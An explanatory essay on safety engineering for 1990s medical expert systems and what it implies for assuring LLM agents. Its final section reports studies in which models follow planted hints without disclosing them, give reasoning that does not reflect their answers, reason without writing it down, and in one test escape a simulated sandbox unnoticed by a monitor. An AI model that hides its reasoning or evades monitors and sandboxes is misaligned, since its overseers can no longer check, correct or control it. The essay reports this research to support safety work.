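# What 1990s safety engineering for medical expert systems can teach the assurance of LLM agents

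## What were medical expert systems, and why was soundness not enough?

An expert system is a program that uses a general inference procedure to draw conclusions from facts and rules written by people. Researchers at Stanford University began building an early one for chemistry in the mid-1960s and applied the approach to medicine in the early 1970s. The medical programs were clinical decision support systems, which advise clinicians on diagnosis or treatment. A system could do everything its builders intended and still hurt a patient, and better programming would not solve that problem. Around 1990 a group led by John Fox, a psychologist by training who worked on medical AI at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, began to work on it, and over the following decade the group developed methods to address it. Developers now give comparable tasks to agents built on large language models.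 The London group's methods are a natural place to look for help, but many of them assume that the system uses rules that a person wrote and a clinician can read.

### Facts, rules and inference

A fact, in an expert system, is a short statement that relates one thing to another: leukaemia is a kind of cancer, anaemia is a side effect of chemotherapy. A rule has an if-part and a then-part, and the program may add the then-part to what it holds true whenever the if-part is satisfied. Fox, in *A Short Account of Knowledge Engineering*, a tutorial for newcomers, gives this pair:

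- If anaemia is present, then an iron supplement is needed.
- If anaemia is present and the spleen is enlarged, then investigation is needed.

Facts and rules make up the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them to a patient's data, either forward or backward. Working forward, it compares the data with the rules' if-parts, adds the conclusions of any rules that match, and repeats, since a new conclusion may satisfy another rule. Working backward, it starts from a question, such as whether the patient needs iron, finds the rules that could answer it, and prompts the clinician for any missing data.

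A patient with anaemia and an enlarged spleen satisfies both rules. The enlarged spleen may be a sign of serious disease, for which iron might be the wrong treatment, so the engine has to give the more specific rule precedence. Fox used the example to explain this kind of control. It also shows how easy the system is to inspect, because a haematologist who has never programmed can read the two rules and object to one of them.

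The best-known forerunner was MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on choosing antibiotics. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, recall that the team chose rules partly because the physicians on the project could follow and criticise a chain of them. MYCIN picked its diagnoses from a fixed list of 120 organisms. It did well in evaluations but was never used on hospital wards, and the team retired its infectious disease knowledge base in 1978, according to the same book's closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*.

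ONCOCIN, its successor for cancer treatment, was built to help oncologists follow protocols, the detailed plans of clinical trials under which they treat many patients. In *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues wrote that a typical protocol was 40 to 60 pages long and that a major centre used 30 to 60 of them, more than any physician could remember. One of ONCOCIN's rules for two drug combinations was roughly: if this is the first cycle after an aborted one, and the blood counts do not require a reduction, give 75 percent of the previous dose. The physician could accept or change the program's recommendation, and the program recorded any change.

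However, readable rules did not make systems predictable. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987), found that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians. One reason it gave is that rules look independent but interact, so whoever writes one has to anticipate its effect on every other. A base of 500 rules contains 124,750 pairs, and three rules can also act together.

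### What Fox asked for in 1990

By the end of the 1980s, British television had covered the dangers of expert systems, and a 1989 report of the Council for Science and Society, chaired by Margaret Boden, had included calls to restrict unsupervised systems in safety-critical settings. Fox (1990) took up the concern in *Safe expert systems*, an editorial in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*. He wrote that catastrophic errors would be even worse if nobody could establish their causes.

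The standard remedy of the time was statistical decision theory, in which the decision maker estimates the probability of each outcome of each action, multiplies it by the value of that outcome, adds up the products for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Fox accepted that this was sound, but objected that it is inflexible when something unanticipated happens and gives little guidance on noticing that a decision is needed, working out what kind of decision it is, or drawing up the options. Good human experts do these things and know when to make an exception to a general rule. He concluded that even a clever combination of logic and probability was not an adequate basis for fully autonomous decisions.

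So he added requirements of a different sort, under the heading of responsibility. If a decision leads to an error, it must be possible to establish why. Where practical and appropriate, a skilled supervisor should be able to override the system. Supervisors or auditors should be able to examine the options, the data that bear on them, the assumptions (about the reliability of a reading, for instance) and the conclusions. They should also be able to inspect the goal of the decision and the justification for the method.

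A rule-based system can largely meet these demands. ONCOCIN could translate its rules into English, and the physician could read an explanation of each recommendation before ending the session. Fox's group went further and had the program store explicit arguments for and against each option. But a program can only record the reasons it has. Without the rule about the spleen from the pair above, the system would recommend iron for the patient with the enlarged spleen. Its explanation would cite the anaemia and the remaining rule, and nothing in it would look wrong.

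### Sound reasoning, harmful advice

An expert system is sound if its conclusions follow correctly from its rules and data. Fox's 1993 paper, *On the soundness and safety of expert systems*, distinguishes soundness from safety.

Suppose a patient on cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, develops an *E. coli* infection, and the hospital has a MYCIN-like system whose rules cover only infections. Gentamicin is a reasonable antibiotic to consider. Buchanan and Shortliffe mention that 82 percent of the *E. coli* isolated at Stanford Hospital were sensitive to it in the laboratory. The system has the right organism and sensitivity, the patient has no allergy, and the last kidney test was normal, so it recommends gentamicin. But both drugs can damage the kidneys. *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, a safety review of cancer protocols by Hammond,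 Harris and colleagues from Fox's institute, lists this combination as one to avoid during cisplatin treatment and immediately after it. An engineer could check every infection rule and find no false statement or faulty inference.

Adding the missing rule to the knowledge base fixes the gentamicin problem now that the gap is known, but Fox, Hammond and colleagues (1994) argued in *Expert systems for safety-critical applications* that this approach cannot work in general. Medical knowledge is always incomplete and often uncertain, and people may understand poorly where a given piece of it stops applying. The advice can therefore be unsafe even when the knowledge base has no demonstrable errors and the software runs as intended. They called this the problem of consequential safety, and thought it inevitable in any practical technology that draws on a field nobody fully understands. Fox and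 Thomson (2003) made the same point in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, using unusual combinations of conditions and local shortages of resources as examples.

This argument rests on the nature of medical knowledge rather than on accident data, which were scarce because so few systems were in clinical use. It still seems right, and it changes where the work has to start. Engineers checking soundness start from the rules and test whether the conclusions follow, but to check safety they need to start from the harm, such as a patient's kidneys failing, and trace how the system's advice could lead to it, including cases where every rule is correct.

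### The RED project

The group got the chance to work on this in a British project called RED, for Rigorously Engineered Decisions. Its money came from a national programme on safety-critical systems, for which the Department of Trade and Industry had put up £9 million and the Science and Engineering Research Council £3 million, as *Contemporary Systems and Cybernetics* (1991), a notice in the journal *Kybernetes*, reported. Applicants had to collaborate, which may help to explain the mixture of partners. The trade-news site Tech Monitor described RED as a three-year project with a budget of £1.3 million and gave each partner's part in it:

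| Partner | Task in RED |
|---|---|
| Imperial Cancer Research Fund, a charity | The underlying theory of decisions and arguments, and an application for managing cancer patients |
| Queen Mary and Westfield College, University of London | Ways to represent general safety concepts, such as "fail-safe", in a decision system |
| Integral Solutions Ltd, a software firm | Software tools that it hoped to license for other applications |
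| Lloyd's Register, which assesses safety-critical software | An application for safety assessment, aimed at ships and nuclear power stations |
| Masons Solicitors, a law firm | Legal liability, including who could be sued when advice went wrong |

Hammond and colleagues define a safety-critical system as one where operator error or system malfunction leads to serious injury, death, environmental damage or financial disaster. The gentamicin case posed a hard question for lawyers because nothing malfunctioned and the operator made no error, unless one blames the physician for taking the advice.

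Fox and colleagues planned three lines of technical work. They would study applications with safety implications to extract general rules for reasoning about safety, and formalise a decision procedure that could apply those rules explicitly. They would also adapt formal methods, the mathematical techniques that software engineers use to specify and verify programs, to knowledge bases. Fox's ambitions went beyond medicine. He later told Luke Muehlhauser, in the interview *John Fox on AI safety*, that RED had aimed at a general architecture for autonomous agents that people could trust at least as far as a human doing a comparable task. The wider research programme led to PROforma, a formal language for writing clinical guidelines as plans, decisions, actions and enquiries that a computer can run. It also led to *Safe and Sound*, a book by Fox and Subrata Das, which Fox (2001) summarised for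 other researchers in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*.

Much of the group's vocabulary came from older safety-critical industries. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm, such as a gentamicin order for a patient on cisplatin. Its risk combines the likelihood and severity of that harm. Fox and Thomson asked developers to make risk as low as reasonably practicable, with effort in proportion to the danger, rather than to remove it entirely.

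To find hazards, engineers use a HAZOP, a hazard and operability study. A team goes through a design step by step and applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to each step. The resulting hazards might include no blood test, more of the drug than the protocol allows, or a blood count that arrives late. A safety rule is an explicit condition that an action must meet to be allowed, regardless of other reasons for taking it. For example, the rule "No kidney-damaging antibiotic during or just after cisplatin" would forbid gentamicin even if it were the best drug for the infection. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Fox and Thomson wanted the safety case to record the safety obligations that the HAZOP had identified, the design changes that met them, and the reasons for thinking those changes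 necessary or sufficient.

### Agents without a rule base

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, in practice an enormous set of numbers. A developer adjusts these numbers using vast amounts of text until the network predicts text well, then adjusts them further to make its answers useful. An LLM agent is an LLM that works on a task over many steps by calling tools. The model produces a request, such as reading a patient's record. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces another request, which may be to place an order, and the cycle continues until the task is finished.

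The agent learned in training how to get from the record to the order. Nobody wrote rules for this, so there is no rule base to read. Its knowledge is far broader than MYCIN's. Medical texts contain repeated warnings about cisplatin and the kidneys, and a current model will very probably answer correctly when a physician asks about gentamicin. But an engineer cannot yet find the warning inside the model, read the conditions under which it applies, and confirm that it will take effect forty steps into a task in which nobody has asked about kidneys.

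Soundness meant that conclusions follow from the rules, so the term has no clear meaning for a system without rules. *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on software with machine-learned parts, says that developers may be unable to define correctness for a model, and advises them to treat every model as an unreliable component and build a safe system around it. People working on expert systems saw the difficulty early. *Guest Editorial* (Robertson, 1997), which introduced a journal issue on safety, observed that neural networks need a different, statistical kind of safety argument, whose main concern would be how the system behaves on inputs outside its training. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still warns that existing risk management techniques may not be fully sufficient when machine learning becomes a component of a safety system.

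An agent's operator can put the sentence about kidney-damaging antibiotics into its written instructions, where it looks just like a 1990s safety rule. An expert system's inference engine applied such a rule by a fixed procedure whenever its conditions held. For the agent, the sentence is one more piece of input, and the operator has to measure how reliably the agent complies with it.

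## How did argument-based systems reach a clinical recommendation?

MYCIN and its successors chained rules together until they reached a conclusion. The systems that John Fox's group built instead collected the reasons for and against each treatment a doctor might consider and combined them into a verdict on that treatment. They then decided whether to commit to one of the treatments. In *The CREDO stack*, a short retrospective, Fox traces this procedure to laboratory studies in which a qualitative account described human decisions at least as well as the usual numerical models did.

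The group also had a practical motive, because statistical decision theory needs a probability for every outcome. Fox and Parsons point out in *Arguing about beliefs and actions* that reliable probabilities are often hard to get. A doctor may know that weight loss makes cancer more likely, but not by how much. The group wanted programs that could use such knowledge without requiring a probability.

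### From Toulmin's scheme to a triple

The group's idea of an argument resembles that of Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who asked in the 1950s why formal logic had so little bearing on everyday disputes. In one of Toulmin's examples, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the datum behind it is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant connecting the two is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If someone challenges the warrant, the person making the claim can cite its backing, which is the legislation on nationality in the colonies. The claim also carries a qualifier, "presumably", because there are possible rebuttals, such as that Harry's parents were both foreigners or that he has since become an American.

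Toulmin left the scheme informal, which made it unusable for a computer. Fox and Parsons write each argument as a triple:

(sentence : grounds : sign)

The sentence is Toulmin's claim. The grounds are the facts and rules from which the program derived it, and the sign takes over the job of "presumably" by indicating how much confidence they warrant. Suppose the database holds a fact, a1, that the patient has lost weight, and a rule, r1, that weight loss points to cancer. The program can then derive:

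(cancer : a1, r1 : +)

In words, the patient's weight loss increases confidence that the patient has cancer, by an unstated amount. The program records the grounds for a conclusion while deriving it, so it cannot cite a rule it did not use. The reasons an LLM prints do not have this guarantee.

Recording the grounds also lets one argument attack either the conclusion or the grounds of another. *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning* (Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson, 2013), a conference paper that first appeared in 1993, calls the first rebutting and the second discounting. A test that rules out cancer rebuts the argument above. The discovery that the clinic's scales were faulty discounts it, because a1 no longer stands, but faulty scales are not evidence against cancer. In one version of the method, the program drops every argument defeated in either way and combines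 the rest.

### Signs and aggregation

Fox and Parsons describe several sets of signs, which they call dictionaries. Some contain numbers, such as probabilities. The most useful of the simple ones has four symbols:

- **++** confirms the sentence outright.
- **+** supports it, by an unknown amount.
- **−** opposes it, by an unknown amount.
- **−−** excludes it outright.

Weight loss is an argument for cancer (+), and the patient's youth is an argument against it (−). Usually several arguments bear on the same claim, and the rule that combines them into one verdict is called aggregation, or flattening in some of the group's papers.

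The simplest rule is to subtract the number of opposing arguments from the number of supporting ones and rank the options by the result. This assumes that all arguments with the same sign are equally strong, which Fox and Parsons thought reasonable when nobody knows their relative strength. The program stops counting if it finds a ++ argument, because that argument establishes certainty and ordinary arguments can't add to it.

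The alternative is a table that makes no assumption about strength. The program looks up the first two signs, combines the result with the third, and continues until it has used them all.

| | ++ | + | − | −− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **++** | ++ | ++ | ++ | conflict |
| **+** | ++ | + | ? | −− |
| **−** | ++ | ? | − | −− |
| **−−** | conflict | −− | −− | −− |

The question mark means the verdict is undecided. Confirming and excluding arguments override all others but not each other, so if both exist for the same sentence, the database is contradictory. Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson did not regard such contradictions as a defect, because medical opinions sometimes flatly contradict each other and a practical system must be able to represent that.

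The two rules give different results in ordinary cases. With ten supporting arguments and one opposing, counting gives +9 and the table gives a question mark. The table better reflects the uncertainty, because the opposing argument might be stronger than the other ten together, but a doctor who has to choose a treatment can do little with a question mark. The group's prescribing software used counting.

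### A decision in PROforma

PROforma, the group's guideline language, gave the method a fixed place in a larger procedure. *PROforma* (Fox, Johns and colleagues, 1996) describes four classes of task. A plan is a set of subtasks, usually ordered, that serve a clinical objective. A decision is a choice between options. An action happens outside the computer, such as an injection, and an enquiry obtains information, such as a laboratory result. The paper's example, a French protocol for limited breast cancer, opens with a decision between mastectomy and conservative treatment. Conservative treatment is a plan that contains surgery, radiotherapy and a further decision between hormones and chemotherapy.

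An author first draws this network as a diagram that a specialist can read, then fills in a template for each task. The template for a decision has five parts. The last column below illustrates how an author might fill them in for a patient with osteoarthritis.

| Part | What it contains | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | The options | Naproxen and other drugs for joint pain |
| Arguments | Rules for the pros and cons of each candidate | If the patient has an airways disease, that is an argument against naproxen |
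| Commitment rules | The conditions for taking the decision | Recommend the drug with the highest net count |
| Sources | Where relevant information comes from | The patient's record, questions to the patient |
| Mandatory information | What the program must know before it commits | Allergies, current drugs |

Naproxen comes from a consultation that Fox and Parsons describe. The program was CAPSULE, which the group built to help general practitioners choose drugs. The patient had a history that included asthma, high cholesterol and eczema, and had come back with mild osteoarthritis, a recurring complaint. CAPSULE listed possible treatments and found four arguments for naproxen:

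- It is a generic drug rather than one company's branded product.
- The *British National Formulary*, the standard British reference on prescribing, recommends it for this condition.
- It had worked for this patient before.
- The patient preferred it to the other treatments he had tried.

The one argument against naproxen was a caution about using it in patients with chronic airways obstruction. Subtracting this from the four arguments in favour gives a score of +3. Fox and Parsons admitted that this procedure may look trivial, but they thought it effective.

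The caution carries a − sign in this calculation. If whoever wrote the knowledge base had given it −− instead, the program would exclude naproxen, because in the table −− combined with any number of + signs is still −−. That one-character change would reverse the verdict even though the patient, the drug and the medical evidence were the same.

The right sign depends on medical knowledge that the logic does not contain. Drugs like naproxen can trigger a severe attack in some people with asthma, but many others tolerate them. This patient had already taken naproxen with good results, so a − seems defensible. For someone who once had an asthma attack after taking aspirin, the author should have used −−. Two separate rules would cover both patients if the author thought of the difference and the record mentions the earlier attack. The program derives +3 from − and an exclusion from −−. It is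 sound in both cases, but its safety depends on the author's judgement about the sign.

Designers also had to keep the signs consistent as the knowledge base changed. Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, used the language for a system that helped pharmacists monitor patients with high blood pressure. They found that each argument belonged to a single candidate, so a designer had to copy any argument that applied to several. A designer who later changed one copy could easily overlook the others. The airways caution, for instance, applies to both ibuprofen and naproxen. If a designer changed the sign to −− for naproxen alone, the program might then rank ibuprofen first.

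### Belief, value and commitment

The table is for beliefs, so using it on naproxen glosses over a difficulty. "The patient has cancer" is true or false, and arguments for it are evidence. "The patient should have chemotherapy" is a different kind of sentence, and Fox and Parsons noticed that "support" changes its meaning between the two. Symptoms support a diagnosis by making it more likely, whereas cancer supports chemotherapy because cancer is intolerable and something ought to be done about it. That step involves a value judgement even if every fact is certain.

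They therefore proposed separate logics for beliefs, values and the expected value that results from combining them. Their example is a patient with colonic polyps, bowel growths that are harmless for now but could become cancerous.

| Kind of argument | Content in the polyps case | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The patient has polyps; surgery would prevent them from becoming malignant; surgery has side effects | ++ |
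| Belief | Polyps may lead to cancer; cancer may lead to death | + |
| Value | Avoiding death is as desirable as anything can be | ++ |
| Value | Avoiding the side effects is desirable | + |
| Expected value | There is a case for surgery, and a case for not operating | + each |
| Preference | The side effects are preferable to death, so surgery is preferable to no surgery | ++ |
| Closure | There are no arguments that veto surgery | ++ |
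| Commitment | Operate | ++ |

The case for surgery gets only a +, although death is intolerable, because two links in the chain that leads to death are uncertain. The case against also gets a +, so counting would produce a tie. The preference for side effects over death breaks it. A patient can accept all the medical facts and still reject that preference, but would have trouble finding where it came in if the system used a single list of pros and cons.

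Fox and Parsons did not try to justify particular values. They accepted that a value might ultimately rest on nothing better than "because I say so" or "because the law says so", and wanted the program to record which basis it had. If one value argument is that a state is completely desirable and another is that it is completely undesirable, the program marks a contradiction and does not let them cancel out. Their example is euthanasia, where killing is absolutely prohibited but someone the decision maker loves is in intolerable pain. They thought people would have to bring in considerations from outside the original decision to resolve such a conflict.

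The theory was much less finished for values and expected values than for beliefs. For beliefs, the group could show that the four-sign system was sound and complete if + means an increase in probability. It had no such proofs yet for values and expected values, and Fox and Parsons called that work preliminary. This matters for safety because, under their table for expected values, the order in which a program combines arguments can change its recommendation. In that table, −− combined with + gives −, while the table for beliefs gives −−. Naproxen has four + arguments and one −−. If the program combines the four + arguments first, it gets +, and adding the −− turns this into −, so it rejects naproxen. If it starts with the −−, the first + reduces it to − and the second reduces that to a question mark, so it reaches no verdict.

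A prohibition that must hold whatever the benefits is therefore better kept out of the weighing. *Delivering clinical decision support services* (Fox, Glasspool and colleagues, 2010) describes the final step of a decision as a commitment based on the options' relative merits and on other criteria, such as safety. PROforma applications could also include "watchdogs", which monitored the patient's record for hazards while the rest of the guideline ran.

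### When to stop looking for arguments

A preference is only as good as the arguments found so far. Fox and Parsons worried that a program might act on its current favourite when, a little later, it could have built an argument that the action would be disastrous. They wanted a further condition, which they called closure, before any commitment that could not be undone:

best(A) : G : ++  
safe(A) : cir : ++  
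therefore commit(A) : (G, cir) : ++

The first line means that, on the grounds G, the arguments for action A are stronger than those for any alternative. The second means that no further argument could change the choice, and "cir" labels the grounds for that claim. The program may commit to A only if it has both lines.

The program can establish the second line in two ways. It can show that no available information could change which action is best. In the polyps case, if nobody has checked whether the patient can tolerate an anaesthetic, the program has to wait, because the answer might overturn the preference for surgery. It can also show that the harm from waiting would outweigh the value of the information, as it might for a patient who is bleeding heavily.

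Citing the philosopher John Pollock, Fox and Parsons warned that any practical system must take seriously the computational problem of checking that no further relevant arguments exist. If 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient are still unknown, they can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and each combination may allow different arguments. In the polyps example, Fox and Parsons entered the closure argument with a ++ instead of deriving it.

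Even a perfect check would cover only the arguments that the knowledge base can produce. The infection system in the gentamicin example had no rule about kidney damage from cisplatin, so it could have searched every combination of its facts and rules, established closure and still committed to gentamicin. PROforma's mandatory information is a less demanding substitute for the full search. The author lists in advance the facts that the program must have before it decides, which works for the dangers that the author foresaw.

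### The CAPSULE experiment

Walton, Gierl and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases*, tested whether such computer support helped doctors. They invited 50 general practitioners, picked at random from the 165 in the Oxford district, and 42 took part. The cases came from the notes of 43 patients seen by three doctors at one health centre on one morning in May 1994. A panel of two general practitioners, two clinical pharmacologists and a pharmacist agreed on a ranked list of treatments for each case.

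Each doctor prescribed for 36 cases on a laptop in their own consulting room. For 12 cases, the screen showed an alphabetical list of drugs. For another 12, it showed CAPSULE's short list, with the best drug at the top. For the remaining 12, it showed the same short list, and the doctor could also open the reasons behind each suggestion. Two other doctors, who did not know who had written each prescription, scored the prescriptions from 0 to 8 by how close they were to the panel's choice, with up to four points for the drug and up to two each for the dose and the duration.

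| Median result | Alphabetical list | Ranked list | Ranked list with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the doctor passed over a cheaper, equally effective drug | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Prescribing score, out of 8 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

The improvement over the alphabetical list was clear and statistically significant. Drug costs did not change significantly, because the doctors chose cheaper equivalents in some cases and more expensive, more effective drugs in others.

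Adding the arguments to the ranked list made no measurable difference to how well the doctors did. Of the 42 doctors, 17 never opened these reasons, and only 5 of the 41 interviewed found them helpful. This surprised Walton and colleagues, since opening a reason took one keystroke or mouse movement. Their pilot study had looked more promising, with doctors passing over a cheaper equivalent in 20 percent of cases with the ranked list and in 12 percent with the reasons added. Fox and Parsons cited the main trial as evidence that this kind of support is extremely useful, but they gave results only for the alphabetical list and the ranked list with reasons, omitting those for the ranked list alone.

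A mistake in the design weakens this comparison in particular. Each set of 12 cases should have appeared equally often at each level of support, but doctors who could see the reasons got the first set four times as often as either of the others. The mix of cases was similar for the alphabetical list and the plain ranked list, so the evidence that ranking helped is stronger. Walton and colleagues concluded after further analysis that the mistake had not biased the outcome. They disclosed that the Imperial Cancer Research Fund was developing CAPSULE commercially at the time.

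The experiment also could not test whether the argument method picks good drugs for new patients, because the developers had built a knowledge base of 800 facts that reproduced the panel's decisions on these cases exactly. Any doctor who followed the program would score well, so the trial measured how far doctors would follow it. In a real surgery, doctors would also have had a patient to attend to and other things to do, and the program would have relied on whatever data the practice computer held. Walton and colleagues could not reproduce the panel's choices without knowing what the patient preferred and what had worked before, and general practitioners' computers recorded neither. Without those two facts, naproxen's score in the earlier example falls from +3 to +1.

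No one took any of the drugs, so the trial could not show whether patients did better or came to harm. It was also too small to detect rare dangers reliably. If a dangerous combination occurs once in a thousand prescriptions, the chance of seeing it at least once in 40 ordinary cases is about 4 percent.

Later trials of PROforma systems shared some of these limits. *PROforma guidelines and care pathways* (Fox, Patkar and colleagues, 2006) reviewed eight trials, all with favourable results. In one, clinicians adjusting drug doses for children with leukaemia departed from the protocol on 37 percent of occasions without the software and never with it, but the cases were old ones, and the review calls the result indicative rather than definitive. Another trial, of a system for choosing HIV drugs, involved real patients, and many more of them reached the target level of virus in the blood when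 their doctors had the system's advice. This is better evidence of benefit than anything from CAPSULE, although the trial tested the whole system and did not isolate the contribution of the arguments.

### Is it reasonable to count arguments?

CAPSULE ranked drugs by counting arguments, which a probabilist would object to. In *Argumentation and decision making*, Parsons and Fox report that decision theorists had strongly criticised human judgement for breaking the rules of probability. Parsons and Fox agreed with them that a procedure with safety implications needs a sound theoretical basis, because a program should not copy people's mistakes.

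The trouble with counting is easiest to see in a diagnosis. Probability theory has its own way of adding up evidence. If the findings are independent of each other, given the presence or absence of the disease, then:

log(final odds) = log(starting odds) + the sum of log(likelihood ratio) over all findings

The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more common it is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Counting scores each finding as +1 or −1, however large or small its effect on the odds, and ignores the starting odds. Suppose that three findings each double the odds of a disease and a fourth divides them by 20. Counting gives 3 − 1 = +2 in favour, but the odds have fallen to 8/20, or 40 percent, of what they were.

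Another problem is that the arguments may not be independent. Two of the arguments for naproxen were that it had worked before and that the patient preferred it, but he may well have preferred it because it had worked. In that case, CAPSULE counted one reason twice. Fox and Parsons said that their simple aggregation rules ignore the grounds of the arguments, where such an overlap would show up.

The group replied mainly with empirical evidence. In one early study, Fox and others built a rule-based system for diagnosing leukaemia that used numerical weights and agreed with an expert 64 percent of the time. When they allowed only two weights, 1.0 for "certain" and 0.5 for "uncertain", correct diagnoses went up by 5 percent. In another study, which used data on the admission of 140 patients to a coronary care unit, a largely symbolic procedure did at least as well as a probabilistic one. Fox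 and Parsons relied most on a 1996 study by Malcolm Pradhan and others on the sensitivity of belief networks, which are probabilistic models of how diseases and findings depend on each other. They said it showed that getting the qualitative structure of a decision right matters much more than the precision of the numbers.

These results make a good case against spending years refining probabilities, but they are weaker support for counting arguments. A belief network with imprecise numbers still distinguishes strong evidence from weak and represents which findings overlap, and counting does neither. All three studies also measured performance across many cases. A program can do well on that measure and still go wrong with the occasional patient for whom one argument should outweigh all the others, and a sample of 140 may include no such patient.

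## Can an LLM agent's stated reasons do the work of those arguments?

Counting arguments is a crude way to choose a drug, but anyone could check how CAPSULE had done it. Naproxen's score of +3 came only from the arguments, so if a doctor deleted the patient's preference, the score had to fall to +2. The doctor could work out in advance whether naproxen would still come first.

An LLM can write a list of pros and cons that looks just like CAPSULE's, but the list is more generated text, and nothing guarantees that the recommendation came from it. A stated explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be medically correct and convince a specialist.

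An LLM generates text in small pieces, and each piece depends on everything before it, so an explanation written after the answer can't have influenced that answer. Many current models write out their reasoning first, called a chain of thought. The answer then depends on the reasoning, but also directly on the question and on whatever the model computes without writing it down. The written reasoning may account for all, some or none of the answer, and it takes an experiment to find out which.

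### Planted hints and deleted findings

Researchers can't look up the true cause of an LLM's answer, so they introduce one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation ought to mention it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, the hint was a sentence attributing an answer to a Stanford professor.

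Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran such a test on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their hint was blunter and simply stated that a certain option was correct. These are the results when that option was wrong:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chose the hinted option | 74% | 80% | 85% |
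| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Explanation mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

Developers train the models to do what the prompt tells them, so it isn't surprising that they followed the hint. Leaving the hint out of the explanation is the bigger problem, because a reader would think that the patient's symptoms had led to the wrong answer. In a hospital, the hint could be an earlier doctor's guess in the notes. Claude was more open about the hint but followed the wrong one about as often as the others.

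The exact percentages depend on what counts as a mention. Afolabi and colleagues searched the explanations for certain phrases, which can miss a subtle acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* (2026) used three other LLMs as judges and set a stricter standard. The reasoning had to show that the model relied on the hint, so mentioning it only to dismiss it did not count. But the judges saw only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, so they would have missed any later acknowledgement. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models said they saw no hint but used it anyway.

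There is also a dispute about what it proves when the reasoning doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. This seems right, since a doctor's note that records three real reasons and leaves out a fourth is incomplete but not false. But the omitted reason may be the one that matters for safety. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint could make the reasoning plainly illogical, or it could add a slight bias that builds up almost unnoticed. A clinician might catch the illogical reasoning, but if the bias is slight, every sentence could look reasonable.

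Afolabi and colleagues also ran a test closer to deleting one of CAPSULE's arguments. They required each model to give up to five reasons, each with an exact quotation from the question, then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10 percent of the time.

That number is hard to interpret because exam questions often contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so even a perfectly faithful reasoner would often keep its answer when one is removed. Naproxen would also have stayed first after losing an argument if it had been far enough ahead, but its CAPSULE score would still have changed by exactly one. There is no such score to check for the LLM. Afolabi and colleagues also put some weight on the result that deletions were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to make a right one wrong. For ChatGPT this rests on the eight questions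 it had got wrong, and for the other two models the difference was within the margin of error.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), a larger audit, changed the findings instead of deleting them, testing 14 models on four medical benchmarks. After 72.9 percent of clinically meaningful edits, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not reflect the new evidence, though this rate ranged from 26 percent for one small medical model to 96 percent. Two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible in nearly all of these cases, so keeping it was seldom a mistake, but the reasoning's failure to reflect the change is worrying. Corrupting the reasoning also left accuracy about the same, and the models did no better with written reasoning than without it. The reasoning therefore seems to have had little effect on the answers to these exam questions, which a model may be able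 to answer largely from memory.

### Is visible reasoning still useful evidence?

The case for reading an LLM's reasoning is stronger on long and difficult tasks, where the model may need to write down intermediate results to use them later. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that developers should therefore monitor the reasoning for signs of an intention to misbehave. They called the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommended using it alongside other safeguards.

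Monitoring can work with less complete reasoning than explanation requires. If an agent writes that it will skip the blood count because the laboratory system is slow, that sentence alone is enough to stop the order. But reasoning with nothing alarming in it is only weak evidence that the order is safe.

Early in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance that models could not easily disguise their reasoning. Researchers told models to write their reasoning in a particular way and counted how often they complied. Compliance rates for the frontier models in the study ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percent. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but still did not comply.

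The picture has since become worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. Its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported in December that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

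- **Unwritten reasoning.** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.
- **Control over written reasoning.** Recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still find this hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.
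- **Actions alone.** AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out. For earlier models the figure was below 15 percent.

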